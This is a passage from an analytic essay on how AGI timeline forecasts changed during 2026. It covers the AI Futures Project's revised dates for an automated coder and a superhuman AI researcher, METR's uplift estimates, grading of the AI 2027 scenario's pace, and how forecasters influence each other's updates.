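The August update also changed the question. The AI Futures Project had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, though some of its forecasters had been ignoring such slowdowns. From August, all the forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Dropping an allowance for delays can only bring a date forward, so part of the half-year shortening may come from the new condition. How much is unknown, because the forecasters say they hadn't thought much about the issue before.

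The condition also affects every later correction for elapsed time. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down in 2027, a year without an Automated Coder will no longer count against these forecasts, because they assume no such slowdown. The probability assigned to 2027 would then have to stay there instead of being moved to later years.

#### November

In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was about the end of 2028, the earliest in the group. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so Kokotajlo's median had moved at least a year earlier in 12 weeks.

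METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched that speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

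The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's February 2024 forecast, which many people found extreme, gives only a 21% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 when conditioned on no AGI by November 2026. Even the group's lowest new figure is well above that 21%, which adjusts the old forecast only for elapsed time. The comparison is rough because the old forecast did not define AGI and did not assume that nobody would slow progress down.

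### Measuring progress against a scenario

The AI Futures Project uses evidence from before the event in another way, by comparing actual progress with the dated predictions in *AI 2027* for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

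The scenario has AI taking over all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At a constant fraction p of the scenario's pace, that takes 21/p months:

| Pace | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 |
| 65% | late 2027 |
| 75% | mid-2027 |

Non-arrival adds nothing here. The scenario gave no reason to expect full coding automation before 2027, so its absence in February 2026 was no surprise. Yet raising the pace from 65% to 75% moves the date four months earlier. (Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would add about half a year to the date they calculated in February.)

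The estimated pace depends on many choices of method. In February, averaging across categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding tasks was advancing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against the trajectory the authors had meant to publish, and at 0.66 times against the one they drew on the graph by mistake.

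In August the project also dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85% on a set of real programming problems, where the best model reached only 74.5%. Some of the apparent acceleration since February could therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

Uplift is the hardest part to grade. In both February and August it was well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, after METR's report, they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing in three months reflects the difficulty of measuring uplift as much as it reflects changes in AI.

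### Forecasters who move together

A chart made in spring 2026 collected forecasts from people who had predicted AGI at least twice, with specific dates and roughly similar definitions. Its maker grouped the forecasts into four periods and had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges. In 2023 and 2024, most people moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

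The shared delay in 2025 is less striking than the shared shortenings because a year without AGI pushes everyone's dates later at the same time, even if they forecast independently. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024), Jurkovic gave a median three years away, at the end of 2027, and in February 2026 changed it to the end of 2029. With a constant hazard, waiting alone would account for 14 of those 24 months. Jurkovic attributes the change to forecasts for 2025 having been a bit too bullish, but that only needs to explain the other ten months.

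Elapsed time can't explain why everyone moved earlier in 2026, but the forecasters' judgments were not independent, because many of them follow the same METR measurements and each other. Kokotajlo changed his forecast in early 2025 because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, and gave a new date that August after talking with Greenblatt. In 2026 he chose a longer doubling time for uplift than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. People who change their minds also have more reason to publish a new date than people who don't, so a chart of published updates tends to overstate how much opinion has moved.

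The METR report prompted another round of simultaneous revisions in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If so, the date of a revision is a poor guide to when the evidence for it appeared. Greenblatt's record offers some support for this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt admitted to having badly underestimated AI on software tasks whose results are easy to check, expecting it to handle tasks about four times as long as on METR's tests when the figure was closer to 20. Todd, the only person on the chart whose forecasts moved earlier in 2025, later found that even those forecasts had been too slow.

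Karthik Tadepalli thinks the November revisions went too far. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR's report is about automating AI research and offers no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. They could accept all of METR's findings and bring forward their date for automated research without changing their date for AGI.
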